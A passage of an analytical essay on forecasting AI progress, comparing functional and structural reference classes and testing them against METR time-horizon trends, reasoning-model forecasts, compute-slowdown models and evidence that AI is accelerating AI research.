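Anyone forecasting a future AI system is in the position of the bed-net planner, because they must forecast its architecture, objective and compute before they can place it in a structural class. Such a class is therefore a firm basis for predictions about a system that already exists, or that a company has described in detail, but a much weaker one for an unnamed system of 2029.

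Khosrowi also separates the ways in which two populations can differ, and each has a counterpart in AI. They may have different amounts of some cause, as when the next transformer differs only in having ten times the compute. A scaling law can correct for that. The same cause may also act with a different strength, as compute did in LSTMs and transformers. Correcting for the amount of compute won't fix this, because the rate at which compute lowers error has changed. Or a causal path may be missing. If Steven Byrnes is right about a brain-like learner that doesn't imitate human text, more human text might do almost nothing for it.

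Khosrowi suggests some modest ways to break the circle, such as testing the insecticide on local mosquitoes or asking local people what they would do with a free net. The AI equivalents are to train small versions of a proposed design and to ask engineers what they plan to build. Khosrowi warns that people can misreport what they would do. Engineers at competing companies also have more reason than most people to keep their plans secret.

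Selection by developers is another partial solution. To argue that developers will drop any new design that is bad at coding, a forecaster needs to know about the developers, not the design. The developers exist today, so she can watch what they reward and sell. This is the functional criterion's advantage for systems that nobody has built, and it lasts only as long as developers keep wanting the same things.

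### When the causes move

Robert Lucas's *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976) described how a fitted trend can fail when the people it describes change their behaviour. Economists had found that output tended to be higher when inflation was higher. Their models implied that a government could permanently raise output by accepting permanently higher inflation.

Lucas showed how the data could look like that even if no such bargain existed. Each firm sees the price of its own product, but not the general price level. When its price rises more than it expected, it can't tell whether customers want more of its product or all prices are going up. It guesses that the truth is a bit of both and produces somewhat more. In a simple case this gives

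$$y - y^{*} = k\,(\Delta p - \pi),$$

where $y$ is output, $y^{*}$ is its normal level (both in logarithms), $\Delta p$ is inflation, $\pi$ is the inflation that firms expect and $k$ is a positive number.

Suppose $k$ is 0.5 and firms expect 2% inflation. In a year with 4% inflation, output is 1% above normal. An economist who plots many such years finds a line with a slope of 0.5 and advises the government to aim for 4% permanently. Firms soon expect 4%, the bracket becomes zero and the extra output disappears. The line described the past correctly, and more years from the same period would only have made it look more reliable.

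The slope of METR's trend likewise depends on companies' decisions about how fast to increase compute, how much of it to use for reinforcement learning and which tasks to train on. If a law capped training compute, it would be a mistake to forecast progress with the old doubling time. If a law or company policy took effect once a model reached a certain time horizon, developers would have a new reason to care about the measured horizon, and perhaps to hold it down. The old relation between the horizon and other abilities might then not last.

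Lucas acknowledged that economic models forecast well over short periods, mostly because forecasters kept refitting them to recent data. He modeled this by letting the parameters drift at random from one period to the next. Forecasts for the next few quarters are then adequate, but uncertainty grows without limit as forecasts extend further ahead.

Refitting METR's trend to the models since 2023, or since 2024, is the same practice. METR's three estimates of the doubling time, 196, 131 and 89 days, amount to 1.9, 2.8 and 4.1 doublings a year. Suppose this rate drifts at random, typically changing by one doubling a year over the course of a year. After $T$ years, the typical error in the total number of doublings is $\sqrt{T^3/3}$. This is about 0.6 doublings after one year, or a factor of 1.5 in the time horizon, and 4.6 doublings after four years, or a factor of roughly 25. The drift is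 an assumption, but random drift of this kind, whatever its size, makes a four-year forecast eight times as uncertain, in doublings, as a one-year forecast.

Lucas saw that one could make longer forecasts by estimating how the slope depends on the policy in force, then working out the slope for a new policy. In AI, that means modelling how time horizons depend on compute and other drivers instead of on the date.

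How much the critique matters in practice is debatable. Keynesian economists questioned whether such changes explained the 1970s, when inflation and unemployment rose together. A trend can survive many small changes in the behaviour behind it, but its fit to past data does not ensure that it will survive a large one.

### A working rule

Put together, these arguments suggest a rule for choosing a class:

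- A functional class supports predictions of the capability that developers select for, as long as the drivers of progress last. A driver is a cause, such as growing compute, that produces a trend and that the trend needs in order to continue.
- A structural class supports predictions of properties that depend on mechanism, such as typical errors or the cost of running a system.

Here is how the rule would sort some predictions about the imaginary 2027 model and its successors.

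| Prediction | Do developers select for it? | Better class | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completes half of a set of week-long coding tasks with checkable answers | Yes, heavily | Functional | Compute growth could stall |
| Picks good research projects | Less, because results are slow to judge | Neither is strong | Few measurements |
| Its successors double their time horizon every three to five months | Only indirectly | Functional for the trend in the best systems, structural for this design | One model gives no rate |
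| Cost of working with very long texts | Yes, but the design sets limits | Structural | The company may hide the design |
| Fails oddly in a situation that nobody tests | No | Structural | Nobody has a record of such failures |

The fourth row shows how much we can predict from a system's mechanism before measuring anything. Plain attention relates each token to every earlier one. A text of 10,000 tokens has about 50 million such pairs, and a text of 100,000 tokens has about 5 billion, so ten times the length takes about a hundred times the computation. With a memory of fixed size, it takes only about ten times the computation. If the 2027 model has such a memory, it should need relatively little computation for long texts. Two systems with equal time horizons could therefore differ widely in the computation they need for long texts, and METR's chart wouldn't show the difference.

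Kim would make the best objection to the first half of the rule, which is that drivers do nothing by themselves. Compute improves a system only through its design, and the LSTM and the transformer improved by different amounts with the same compute. So even if we know the drivers will last, we can't conclude that the trend will, and the functional class gets its predictive power from the structural one.

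The objection is right about any single design. It is weaker for the best system available at each date, because developers can choose. If the new design improves more slowly than the transformer, they can go back to the transformer. Write $H_{\text{old}}$ and $H_{\text{new}}$ for the horizons that each design could reach by date $t$. The best available system then has

$$H(t) = \max\big(H_{\text{old}}(t),\, H_{\text{new}}(t)\big) \ge H_{\text{old}}(t).$$

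The old trend gives a lower bound on future capability, but the argument provides no upper bound. A functional class therefore supports the prediction "at least this good by 2028" better than "no better than this by 2028".

Progress could even fall below the old design's trend. Developers have limited compute, and money they spend on a new design can't also keep the old one improving. They might also choose badly. Suppose a new design starts with twice the transformer's time horizon, but its horizon doubles every 200 days instead of every 131. It would stay ahead for about 380 days and then fall behind. A company that had stopped developing transformers in the meantime would need time to return to the old trend.

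The phrase "as long as the drivers last" also lets a defender excuse any break in the trend by saying that some driver must have stopped. The forecaster can prevent this by naming the drivers in advance and saying what would count as their ending, for instance training compute growing less than twofold in a year. If the trend then breaks while compute is still growing fourfold a year, the class itself has failed to support the prediction.

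One objection to the second half of the rule is that developers also select for low cost and few errors. They train models to reduce the errors customers complain about. GPT-3 and the leading models of 2024 were, as far as anyone knows, all transformers, yet the later ones made far fewer errors on MMLU. A prediction of the 2024 errors based on the shared architecture would have been badly wrong. The rule has a similar problem with costs. In Koh and Magee's record, computing kept getting cheaper while engineers replaced one mechanism with another.

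This objection narrows the second half considerably. The general fall in the resources needed for a task belongs with the functional trends, because developers work for it. The structural class can still help predict which jobs take more or fewer resources for a given design. For errors, it is most useful for predicting those that developers haven't noticed or don't have the resources to remove. These errors are like the pilots' toothaches, which appeared only in conditions that had played no part in human evolution.

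Trott found that the same component appears in different places even in copies with identical architecture and data. Systems with the same architecture, objective and compute may therefore differ in the details of their mechanisms, so a structural class can be too coarse for the properties it is supposed to predict. The errors it is best suited to predicting are also the ones nobody has looked for, so the forecaster has almost no record of them to extrapolate from.

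## Comparing both criteria with past forecasts

Several forecasts of AI progress are now old enough to compare with what happened. The best-documented case is the arrival of reasoning models in 2024. These models kept the transformer but were trained differently, so they belong to a new class under a narrow structural criterion but to the old class under a capability criterion. METR has measured models from before and after the change.

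METR's doubling time of 196 days for all models since 2019 averages over that change. Its estimates for later periods are shorter, at 131 days since 2023 (95% interval 107 to 161) and 89 days since 2024, and they give more weight to models that came after the change.

### Forecasting reasoning models from each class

Suppose a forecaster in August 2025, just after the release of GPT-5, wants to predict the longest time horizon over the next 15 months. Of the nine leading models she can use, six are not reasoning models: GPT-2, GPT-3, GPT-3.5, two versions of GPT-4, and GPT-4o. The other three are Claude 3.7 Sonnet (which can answer with or without a long chain of thought), o3 and GPT-5. She fits a straight line to the logarithms of the horizons, either for one of these groups or for all the models together. With METR's January 2026 estimates where they exist, and its older ones for the three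 earliest models, the fits give these forecasts:

| Class | Models | Doubling time | November 2025 | February 2026 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-reasoning only | 6 | 253 days | 0.5 hours | 0.6 hours | 1.4 hours |
| Reasoning only | 3 | 95 days | 8.4 hours | 14 hours | 117 hours |
| All since 2019 | 9 | 197 days | 2.1 hours | 2.7 hours | 7.5 hours |
| All since 2023 | 6 | 134 days | 4.5 hours | 6.6 hours | 29 hours |
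| Measured | | | 5.3 hours | about 12 hours | up to 27 hours, on harder tasks |

The forecast from the non-reasoning class was too low by a factor of ten after three and a half months and by a factor of almost twenty after fifteen. A forecaster who accepted only GPT-4's relatives as evidence would have made this error. The forecast from the reasoning class was close in February 2026 but more than four times too high by November. The mixed class since 2023, which ignores how the models were trained, gave the most accurate forecast at both the start and the end of the period.

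That last result is weak evidence, because a class of three models is so small that one revised data point can change a 15-month forecast by a factor of four. A forecaster in August 2025 would have had METR's older estimates, which put GPT-5 at 138 minutes instead of 214. With those estimates, the three reasoning models give a doubling time of about 135 days and a forecast of 27 hours for November 2026. That is exactly what METR measured, though the match is surely a coincidence. The older estimates also lower the mixed class's forecast from 29 hours to 12.

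The fits also leave out o1 and two versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, because METR's January announcement gives no horizons for them. The Claude models led the field in 2024 without being reasoning models, so including them would raise the non-reasoning line, but hardly enough to close a twentyfold gap.

### A jump or a bend

Whether reasoning models made the horizon jump or only grow faster depends on when the new trend began. In these fits, the non-reasoning and reasoning lines cross at the end of March 2024. OpenAI released o1-preview, its first reasoning model, on 12 September. If the trend changed in March, there was no jump. If it changed only when o1-preview came out, the horizon jumped by a factor of about two and then grew 2.7 times as fast as before.

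Epoch AI tested this more carefully in April 2026. It fitted eight kinds of curve to four capability measures, including a straight line, a line with one bend, several accelerating curves and separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models. It first fitted each curve to only the early data and scored its predictions for the following months, then added one more observation and repeated this. The main score was the prediction error over the next six months.

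The pair of separate lines did best overall on three of the four measures (METR's time horizon, Epoch's own index and a combined index of mathematics tests). The reasoning models jumped once and then progressed two to three times as fast. Several accelerating curves did nearly as well on individual measures, so Epoch could not estimate a precise growth rate.

This is the best evidence that structural information improves a forecast made on a capability scale. A forecaster who also knew which models were reasoning models would have made better predictions than one who knew only the scores and fitted a single line to them. But she could have fitted the steeper line for reasoning models only after several of them existed, and in August 2024 there were none.

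The fourth measure was WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems on which a model gets five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Progress on it didn't speed up, and a single line predicted it best. Epoch suggests that developers had not aimed their reinforcement learning at this restricted setting. But there was only about a year of earlier data, so a change in slope would have been hard to detect. If Epoch's explanation is right, a forecaster can infer little from the fact that a model is a reasoning model without also knowing what its developers rewarded.

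Timing is a problem for the label too. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post from early 2026, points out that Epoch's index also sped up in early 2024, months before o1-preview. Epoch warns that "reasoning" is an untidy category because, within a few months, developers increased reinforcement learning, began to use more compute per answer and trained models to write out their reasoning. Some of the speed-up may have come from changes that started before anyone used the label.

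The speed-up doesn't seem to come from measuring in minutes. In 2024 and early 2025, leading models did pass through the 2-to-30-minute range, where Nguyen and Fithian found the scale nearly flat. But the speed-up also appears in their capability scores, which don't depend on the scale being straight in that range.

### Two forecasts of a slowdown

If reinforcement learning caused the speed-up, there was reason to expect the speed-up to end. *METR Time Horizons* argues that time horizons had been growing about tenfold a year, up from about threefold before 2024, because companies were rapidly expanding reinforcement learning, a stage of training that had started out tiny. Once that stage takes up a sizable share of the budget, it can grow only as fast as the budget does.

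DeepSeek used 3.75% as much compute for R1-Zero's reinforcement learning as for pretraining, which left room for a 27-fold increase before the two were equal. That is less than two steps as large as OpenAI's from o1 to o3. The post's best guess was that growth in time horizons would start to slow in 2026 and return to a seven-month doubling time in 2027. Even so, two years at the faster pace would have left models with time horizons about ten times longer than the old trend implied.

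The slowdown had not appeared by November 2026, when METR's doubling time was still about 3.6 months. The post also allowed for 2027, so it may still prove right. One commenter on the post saw a slowdown in the 80% horizon, where growth after o3 seemed to have returned to its earlier slope and Claude Opus 4.6 sat on the line through o3 and GPT-5.2. If so, the trends at the two success rates had diverged for the first time.

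Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, turned a similar idea into a formula. They took the 15 leading models in METR's original data, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, and described each model's time horizon as

$$h = \gamma_1\, b(d)\,\big(1 + \gamma_2\, r(d)\big),$$

where $d$ is the release date, $b$ is the ability of the underlying language model and $r$ is the extra ability from reasoning. For models that don't reason, $r$ is zero. Both $b$ and $r$ are S-curves. Each grows exponentially at first, reaches half its ceiling at its inflection point and then levels off. The constants $\gamma_1$ and $\gamma_2$ set the scale.

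They multiply the two because reasoning training needs a strong base model to work on. Multiplication also explains how a series of S-curves can look exponential, since the next technology is still growing as one levels off, and the product keeps rising. Ge and colleagues proved this for any number of evenly spaced S-curves. Growth is exponential before the first inflection, weakens with each one that passes, and stops after the last. In that simplified version the doubling time can only get longer, whereas METR's doubling time got shorter. The fitted version can speed up because it switches on the reasoning term partway through.

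They estimated the curves from passes and failures on METR's tasks, then compared the resulting horizons with METR's. They also tried exponentials and flexible curves called splines in place of the S-curves, and fitted a single S-curve to the horizons directly.

| Curve | Mean squared error (square minutes) | Typical miss |
|---|---|---|
| Single S-curve | 27 | 5 minutes |
| Base and reasoning, both S-curves | 204 | 14 minutes |
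| METR's exponential | 340 | 18 minutes |
| Base and reasoning, both splines | 512 | 23 minutes |
| Base and reasoning, both exponentials | 2,875 | 54 minutes |

Of the two S-curves, the one for the base model had its inflection point on 21 November 2024 and the one for reasoning on 6 June 2026. The single S-curve had already passed its inflection point, on 6 June 2025.

Squared error in minutes favours curves that fit the newest models. Giving GPT-2 a horizon of three minutes instead of two seconds adds about 0.6 to the average squared error, while missing GPT-5's 138 minutes by a quarter adds about 79. METR fits the logarithm of the horizon, so being off by a factor of 90 on GPT-2 counts as a large error. The single S-curve's low error therefore shows mostly that horizons grew in a fairly straight line through 2025.

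Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the curves were fitted to different targets, that their own have more parameters, that they scored every curve on the data used to fit it, and that the multiplication still needs testing. They wanted to show that a plateau was a plausible alternative and that forecasts of exponential growth were fragile, and they expected later data to distinguish a plateau from exponential growth.

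Those data arrived quickly. The single S-curve has its inflection point in June 2025, when the leading horizon was a little under two hours. An S-curve is at half its ceiling at that point, so the implied ceiling is roughly four hours. METR had already measured Claude Opus 4.5 at 289 minutes on the same tasks, though with an interval from 110 to 1,268 minutes. The two-part curve stays close to METR's exponential until about July 2026 and then flattens. METR's long-run line was at four or five hours by then, and the reasoning curve had only half its rise left, which suggests a plateau at about ten hours. Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February 2026, and by November METR was measuring up to 27 hours with no sign of levelling off.

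So the forecast of a plateau in 2026 was wrong, at least on METR's measure, though the analysis behind it was partly right. GPT-4o's horizon was barely longer than that of GPT-4, which came out 14 months earlier, and reasoning supplied much of the growth that followed. But Ge and colleagues couldn't include the next component. OpenAI's next-token error started to fall seven times as fast in early 2026, which looks like renewed progress in base models, the part that had supposedly levelled off.

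The forecast was that progress would plateau unless there were significant breakthroughs, and a defender could call the faster pretraining one of those. But if any new source of growth counts as a breakthrough, the forecast can't fail, and it doesn't help answer the question people had, which is how often breakthroughs happen.

The same structural change had led to the opposite error a year earlier. Greenblatt had thought an eight-hour horizon possible by August 2025, which turned out to be about three and a half times too long. People who knew how training was changing could tell that the slope might move, but they were much worse at predicting by how much or for how long.

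### One year after 320 minutes

METR's three doubling times make a cleaner test because they differ only in how far back the class of models goes. Starting from Claude Opus 4.5's horizon of 320 minutes in November 2025, they predict a horizon a year later of about 19 hours using models since 2019, 37 hours using models since 2023, and 92 hours using models since 2024. The measured horizon was 27 hours, so the first forecast was too low by a factor of 1.4, the second was too high by a factor of 1.4, and the third was too high by a factor of more than three.

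The long records did not clearly forecast better, because METR changed its tasks between the two measurements, which probably shifted the measured level. A doubling time of 3.6 months, sustained all year, would have raised the horizon from 320 minutes to about 52 hours, more than METR measured. Either the new tasks give shorter horizons than the old ones for the same model, or growth was slower for part of the year. On rate alone, 3.6 months is about 110 days, which is between the estimates from the 2023 and 2024 classes and well below 196 days.

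Cotra's forecasts show the same difficulty. In January 2026 she started from the long-run rate, which implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year, but raised her median to 24 hours because the recent rate might be faster. By March she was guessing over 100 hours, if that could be measured.

She changed her mind because of Claude Opus 4.6, which had a horizon of about 12 hours. METR's set had 19 software tasks that METR estimated would take people more than eight hours. The model solved 14 of them at least some of the time, and four reliably. Agents had also written a web browser and a C compiler, which would take people weeks or months, although those jobs came with unusually exact specifications.

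With a few weeks of 2026 left, the January forecast looks good and the March forecast looks about four times too high. To grow from 12 hours in February to 100 at the end of December, horizons would have had to double about every 108 days. METR reported almost exactly that rate in its November update. Cotra's March forecast therefore went wrong mainly because it started from 12 hours, a single measurement with an interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Growth at the same rate from 5.3 hours gives about 42 hours.

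She saw the problem at the time and wrote that she didn't take the 12 hours literally. The result fits ErnestScribbler's finding that METR's doubling time is much more reliable than any single horizon. Still, the comparison is a bit unfair to her, because she was forecasting performance on tasks like those in METR's old set, and the 27 hours comes from newer and harder ones.

More ambitious forecasts have done worse when checked against work inside AI companies. Naam compared the original *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI rapidly takes over AI research, with what OpenAI and Google reported about their own staff's use of the models. The scenario's horizons for tasks completed with 80% success were 111 and 114 times too long. Much of that gap comes from comparing tidy benchmark tasks with messy real ones, so the gap is a poor test of the scenario's growth rate.

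### Curves that agree until the data run out

A forecaster who has settled on a class still has to choose the shape of its trend. A forum post, *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, tried four shapes on METR's data up to GPT-5.2. Like Epoch's index, it estimated each system's ability and each task's difficulty together, and it let ability grow over time in one of four ways:

- in a straight line, which means an exponential time horizon;
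- as a quadratic, which speeds up;
- as a power law, which can speed up or slow down;
- as an S-curve, which levels off.

The method is Bayesian. It starts with a spread of possible values for every unknown, and the data narrow that spread. To compare the shapes, the author scored how well each one predicted results left out of the fit. The scores were so close that the data gave no real reason to prefer any of them. The forecasts were far apart. The post gives these average dates at which the 50% horizon reaches a month and then 125 years, a length that some forecasters associate with fully automated coding, with 95% intervals in brackets:

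| Shape | One month | 125 years |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | September 2028 (March 2028 to May 2029) | July 2032 (June 2031 to October 2033) |
| Quadratic | November 2027 (March 2027 to October 2028) | December 2029 (July 2028 to March 2032) |
| Power law | January 2028 (May 2027 to January 2029) | June 2030 (December 2028 to January 2033) |
| S-curve | Almost never | Almost never |

The dates look late next to METR's, probably because the post counts a month as about 720 calendar hours rather than 167 working hours. At the post's doubling time of 4.3 months, exponential growth from 320 minutes reaches 167 working hours in September 2027. The definition of a month has little effect on the gaps between the rows.

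The three rising curves reach one month on dates up to ten months apart, and 125 years on dates up to two and a half years apart. For a fifth curve, in which ability becomes infinite on a finite date, the data did not change the author's prior estimate of that date. The author concludes that prior beliefs decide which curve to choose, which seems right for the first half of 2026. Measurements since then have made a plateau at a few hours untenable, but they do little to distinguish a steady exponential from a slowly accelerating one.

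The author also argued that METR's horizons at 80% success were about ten times too long, because tasks of equal length vary so much in difficulty. In the comments, a METR researcher replied that METR's fitting method already allows for most of that variation, and the author accepted that the post had misdescribed the method. The estimates for Claude Opus 4.5 were still far apart, at 42 minutes from METR and about 5 minutes from the post. A statistician who works with METR suspected that the post had treated guesses of how long tasks take humans as measurements. The choice of definition moves the date of the month-long milestone at 80% success by 11 to 20 months, more than the choice among the three rising curves moves it at 50% success.

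A forecaster cannot use the functional criterion alone to choose between these curves, however carefully the class is defined, because they all use the same systems on the same scale. The forecaster also has to know something about why horizons grow, such as whether compute will keep increasing or whether AI is speeding up its own development.

### Forecasts from before language models

METR's record is short, but forecasts about AI go back much further. *What AI can currently do is not the story* (Erdil, 2025) collects cases in which forecasters expected the next kind of AI to resemble the AI of their own day.

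In 2013 the economist Carl Frey and the machine-learning researcher Michael Osborne estimated which jobs computers could take over. They reasoned that a computer can do only what a programmer can write rules for. Within a few years neural networks were learning tasks that nobody could write rules for. After 2012 most successful systems learned from labelled examples to predict a label, and the book *Prediction Machines* told businesses to think of AI as cheap prediction. Models that write and draw came later. In both cases the forecasters accurately described a class of systems by how they were built, but assumed that the systems that followed would belong to it too.

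Classifying systems by ability didn't prevent poor forecasts either. In 2016 the AI researcher Andrew Ng published a table of what AI could do. As Erdil notes, it had no row for answering questions, reading comprehension, generating images, programming or mathematics. Nobody could have plotted a trend for programming then, because every system would have scored zero. In 2012 the economist Robin Hanson asked AI experts how far the field had come towards human-level ability in the previous 20 years. He extrapolated from their answers and estimated that getting there would take a century or more. This was a functional forecast, though it measured progress by expert opinion, and few people would defend it now.

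Frey and Osborne's reasoning has held up better than their premise. They expected computers to do well on tasks where success is "quantifiable and can readily be evaluated". AI still improves fastest on such tasks, but now because checkable answers make them easy to use in reinforcement learning. The claim about which kind of task computers would master first remained correct even though the mechanism changed completely, which is roughly what the working rule would lead us to expect for an ability that developers can select for.

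Erdil's most recent example is a forecast by Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, that AI will add about 0.7% to output over ten years. Acemoglu starts with the 20% of tasks (by wages) that language models might affect and assumes that automating 23% of those would be profitable, which gives 4.6% of all tasks. Labour is about half the cost of these tasks and AI saves about 30% of it, so their cost falls by 15%. A 15% cut in cost is a 17.6% gain in productivity, and 4.6% of that is about 0.8%. Erdil thinks this is a fair estimate for a technology that is just a better language model, but he objects to the assumption that the list of affected tasks will stay the same for ten years. The ten years run into the 2030s, so the outcome is not yet known.

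He concludes that extrapolation predicts the rate of progress well on tasks that AI can already do to some degree, and badly on tasks it can't do at all. For the latter, he would start from the human brain, which runs on roughly $10^{15}$ operations a second, learns with about $10^{24}$ operations by the age of 30, and uses a learning algorithm that fits into a genome of under 100 megabytes. Leading developers already had that much compute, so the missing part was the algorithm.

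To guess when they will find it, he assumes the search could take anywhere from the compute the field has used so far (at most about $10^{30}$ operations) to the compute evolution could have used (at most $10^{45}$), with every factor of ten equally likely. If total compute grows a thousandfold by 2030, the field covers three of those fifteen factors of ten, which gives a 20% chance. He halves this because the whole approach might be wrong, then says the true figure should be well above 10%, since developers can make up for a worse algorithm with more compute.

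This mixes the two criteria in an unusual way, putting the brain in the reference class because of what it can do and using how the brain is built only to set limits on the resources needed. The result depends almost entirely on the even spread over fifteen factors of ten, and there is no record of past searches to check that spread against. An earlier forecast of the same type has held up surprisingly well, though. In 1999 the inventor Ray Kurzweil combined an estimate of the brain's computing power with Moore's law and arrived at human-level AI in 2029.

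Erdil chose his cases to make a point, and he doesn't count the forecasters who correctly expected more of the same. There must have been many of them among people forecasting one or two years ahead, because most years don't bring a new kind of system.

### How much the cases can show

These examples are less independent than they look. The class fits, the two S-curves, the three doubling times, Cotra's forecasts and the Bayesian curves all draw on one series of measurements, and most of the later ones are tested against the same number, METR's figure for November 2026. If that figure is wrong by a factor of two, several conclusions here would change together. Cotra's January forecast would look too low or a little high, depending on the direction of the error, and the ranking of the 131-day and 196-day rates would reverse.

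The series also includes only one large change in training and, as far as outsiders know, no change of architecture, so each prediction has been tested only once. The best systems stayed at or above the old trend, as predicted, but the slope changed when it was predicted to stay the same. Someone who started by treating every success rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely would now put the chance that the best systems stay at or above the old trend after the next such change at two in three, with a 95% range for the success rate of 16% to 99%.

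This one case shows that a change in training can alter the slope by a factor of two or more while leaving the capability scale usable. It is therefore unsafe, as a general policy, either to treat every new training method as creating a new class that can't be forecast or to assume that progress on the same scale will continue at the same rate. The case can't show how often slopes change, and it provides almost no evidence about a change as large as the one Steven Byrnes expects. Koh and Magee's data on a century of computing machines include more transitions, but the engineers who built computers from valves and then from microchips could not first train small copies of the next design or optimize their machines for the benchmark.

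## Making a forecast that uses both criteria

Because a change in training can bend a trend without breaking the scale, a forecaster can read the trend off the capability record and use what she knows about how systems are built to judge how long it will last. She can work in this order:

1. Take the measured trend for the capability in question. Write down its level, its doubling time and how uncertain each one is.
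2. List the drivers behind it, with how fast each is growing and what could stop it.
3. Ask which drivers will still act on the future system, given its likely design.
4. Adjust the rate to match.
5. Write down, with dates, what would take the system out of the class.

Adjusting the rate is the hard part. Lucas wanted economists to derive a slope from its causes, which requires knowing how much the slope changes when a cause weakens. Someone has tried to estimate this for compute, the most important driver.

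### How horizon growth depends on compute

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, asked what would happen to METR's trend if companies' compute grew more slowly. They divide a company's research compute into training compute $C$ and experimental compute $E$, which researchers use to test ideas. A third quantity, $A$, measures how good the algorithms are. If $A$ doubles, the same training run achieves what used to take twice the compute.

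They assume that the time horizon $Y$ depends only on the product of algorithms and training compute:

$$Y = F(AC).$$

They also assume that algorithms improve according to a standard economic model of how research produces ideas:

$$\frac{dA}{dt} \propto A^{1-\beta} E^{\lambda}.$$

Here $\lambda$ measures how much extra experiments help, and $\beta$ measures how much harder ideas become to find as algorithms improve. The equation has no term for researchers, on the assumption that labs have plenty of ideas but too little compute to test them.

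Dividing both sides by $A$ shows that the growth rate of algorithms is proportional to $E^{\lambda}/A^{\beta}$. If algorithms get ahead of experiments, this ratio falls and their growth slows down. If they lag behind, it speeds up. The growth rate therefore settles, within months at present rates, at a fixed multiple of the growth rate of experimental compute. Writing $g$ for growth rates,

$$g_A = \frac{\lambda}{\beta}\, g_E.$$

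Let $\gamma$ be the percentage by which the horizon rises when $AC$ rises by 1%. Then $g_Y = \gamma\,(g_C + g_A)$. If training and experiments keep fixed shares of total research compute $K$, both grow at the rate $g_K$, and

$$g_Y = \gamma\left(1 + \frac{\lambda}{\beta}\right) g_K.$$

This makes horizon growth proportional to compute growth only if $\gamma$ stays constant as compute grows. Whitfill and colleagues infer that it does because the horizon and compute both grew at steady rates between 2019 and 2025, which could not have happened if $\gamma$ had been drifting. With a constant $\gamma$, halving compute growth would also halve horizon growth.

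They used two families of open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, to test whether $\gamma$ is constant. Models within a family differ in size but hardly in algorithms, so if $\gamma$ is constant, the logarithm of the horizon should rise linearly with the logarithm of compute. A single slope for both families accounted for about 91% of the variation, and for 95% after correcting for Meta having trained every size of Llama on the same amount of text. The slope was about 0.45, so doubling the compute lengthens the horizon by about 37%. The test covered only two families, both made up of transformers, and the line flattened a little at the top. The team inferred most of the horizons from other benchmarks and measured the rest less carefully than METR usually does.

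The forecast uses OpenAI's own plans for compute spending up to 2030, as reported by The Information, and assumes that growth then stays at its 2029–30 rate. On this path, compute grows at about the old rate until roughly 2028 and much more slowly afterwards. A one-month horizon at 50% success arrives in 2033 instead of 2029, and at 80% success it arrives seven years later than simple extrapolation suggests.

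The delay is longer at 80% because models reach that milestone later than the 50% one, so more of the progress toward it falls in the slow period. If growth slows by a factor $k$ at time $t_1$, a milestone originally due at a later time $T$ is delayed by $(k-1)(T - t_1)$. By this formula, a delay from 2029 to 2033 requires compute growth to drop to roughly a third of its old rate or less, so OpenAI's projection implies a much sharper slowdown than a halving. If the flattening in the Llama and Qwen data is real, delays are longer still, and a one-week horizon slips by seven years instead of two.

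### From 27 hours to a month of work

Suppose the forecaster wants to know when some public system will have a 50% time horizon of 167 working hours. She starts from METR's figure of 27 hours in November 2026 and needs $\log_2(167/27) \approx 2.6$ doublings. At 3.6 months each, that takes about 9.5 months. If compute growth halved immediately and the proportional rule held, each doubling would take 7.2 months and the wait would be about 19 months.

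A company can't halve its compute growth immediately, because it has already ordered next year's chips. If the slowdown came after six months, 1.7 of the doublings would already have happened, and the remaining one would take seven more months.

| Assumption | Doubling time | Wait | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research speeds up and progress doubles | 1.8 months | 4.7 months | April 2027 |
| All drivers continue | 3.6 months | 9.5 months | September 2027 |
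| Compute growth halves after six months | 3.6, then 7.2 months | 13 months | December 2027 |
| Compute growth halves now | 7.2 months | 19 months | June 2028 |

METR's estimate of the horizon is also uncertain. If the true horizon is half as long, every date moves later by one doubling time, and the September forecast moves to late December.

Suppose the horizon at 80% success is a seventh as long as at 50%, as in the earlier example with $\beta = 0.7$. It then starts at a little under four hours and needs about 5.5 doublings. If compute growth halved immediately, the wait would be about 20 months longer, compared with 9.5 months longer at 50%.

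But recent trends already cast doubt on Whitfill and colleagues' rule. They derived it from a horizon that doubled every seven months, and the horizon has since been doubling about twice as fast. If their theory is right, compute growth should have nearly doubled too. Either the constant of proportionality has changed or the theory leaves out a factor.

### AI that speeds up AI research

Whitfill and colleagues' main model deliberately assumes that only compute limits the search for better algorithms, so AI systems that do research can't speed it up. They say this rules out a "software-only singularity", in which AI improves its own algorithms faster and faster without more chips. An appendix adds human researchers to the equation. In that version, with OpenAI's staff growing 1.6-fold a year, halving compute growth cuts horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%.

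The best evidence about AI's contribution comes from METR's assessment of Anthropic, which ran from mid-August to late October 2026 and included interviews with about 15 employees. METR concluded that the company had made as much progress on benchmarks in one year as in the previous two, as Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and it found nothing that looked likely to hold progress back.

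The size of the speed-up depends on the analysis. METR used AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR's central estimate is 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Other reasonable choices give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and the estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026). This lower estimate could mean that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate its recent gains, or that the company tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do.

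METR tentatively guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, take this to mean that AI alone is speeding up progress about 1.7 times ($2^{0.8} \approx 1.74$). But Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for the 80% figure, so outsiders can check almost none of the case that AI is the cause, though they can check part of the case that progress has sped up.

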